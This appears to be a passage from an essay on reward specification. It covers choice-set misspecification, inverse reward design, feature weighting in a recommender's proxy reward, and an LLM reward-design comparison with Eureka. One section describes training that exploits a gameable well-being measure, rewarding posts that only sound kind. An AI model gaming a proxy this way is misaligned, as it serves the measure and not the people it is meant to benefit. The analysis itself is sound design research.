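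Every method that learns from people's choices depends on assumptions about the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like paying more. In simulations, the median regret from such mistakes was zero, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward.

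Inverse reward design has a version of this problem. The designers' map had no lava, so the robot did not treat lava's omission from the reward as a choice. But every feed affects community well-being, so if the proxy reward omits it, the method would infer that the designers care little about it, when they may not have thought of it.

### The case against putting features first

Each added feature also gives the system something new to game. Suppose the recommender's proxy already contains ad revenue, engagement quality and diversity, and the team adds a measure of well-being on which posts can score highly just by sounding kind. With equal weights, the feed scores 5 on each feature. If none of the measured well-being is real, the true reward is 15, compared with 17.3 without the new feature. At this weight, at least 46% of the measured well-being has to be real for the new feature to increase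 the true reward.

A smaller weight fixes this. If a share s of the measured well-being is real, the best weight for it is s. If 30% is real, a weight of 1 gives a true reward of 16.5, while a weight of 0.3 gives 17.6, slightly better than leaving the feature out. Whether to include a poor measure therefore depends on how much weight it will get. The calculation assumes that the real share stays constant, which is optimistic. Training favours whichever is easier to produce, real well-being or the kind that only shows up in the measure, so the share may fall and the team has to keep measuring it.

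Weights can also be the main obstacle once a reward has sensible features. Yang, Zhou and colleagues compared their system with Eureka, in which a language model revises both the components of a reward and their weights. Eureka's results got worse during revision in 23% of the tasks on one benchmark, and in three quarters of those cases the model had changed only the weights. This alone doesn't show that changing weights is riskier, because the comparison doesn't include the share of successful revisions that changed only weights.

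Better evidence comes from removing the numerical optimiser from their own system, in which a language model chooses the components and the optimiser sets the weights. Scores then fell on all three benchmarks for the same amount of simulation. On one of them, the full system raised the success rate from 45% to 79%, although it also selects components differently from Eureka. The optimiser can tune the weights only because each benchmark has a computable measure of success. Without such a measure, a team would be tuning the weights to another proxy.

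Disagreements about values are often about weights, too. In Denver, the policymakers could name what a bullet should achieve but could not agree on the weights. Suppose one group weights the recommender's attributes 4:3:2:1, with well-being first and ad revenue last, and another group swaps those two weights. The feed that is best for one group then gives the other only 70% of what its own best feed would. Both groups already have the same complete list of features, so searching for more won't settle the disagreement. Equal weights would give each group 91%, but only because this frontier has good compromises in the middle, which the Denver bullets lacked.
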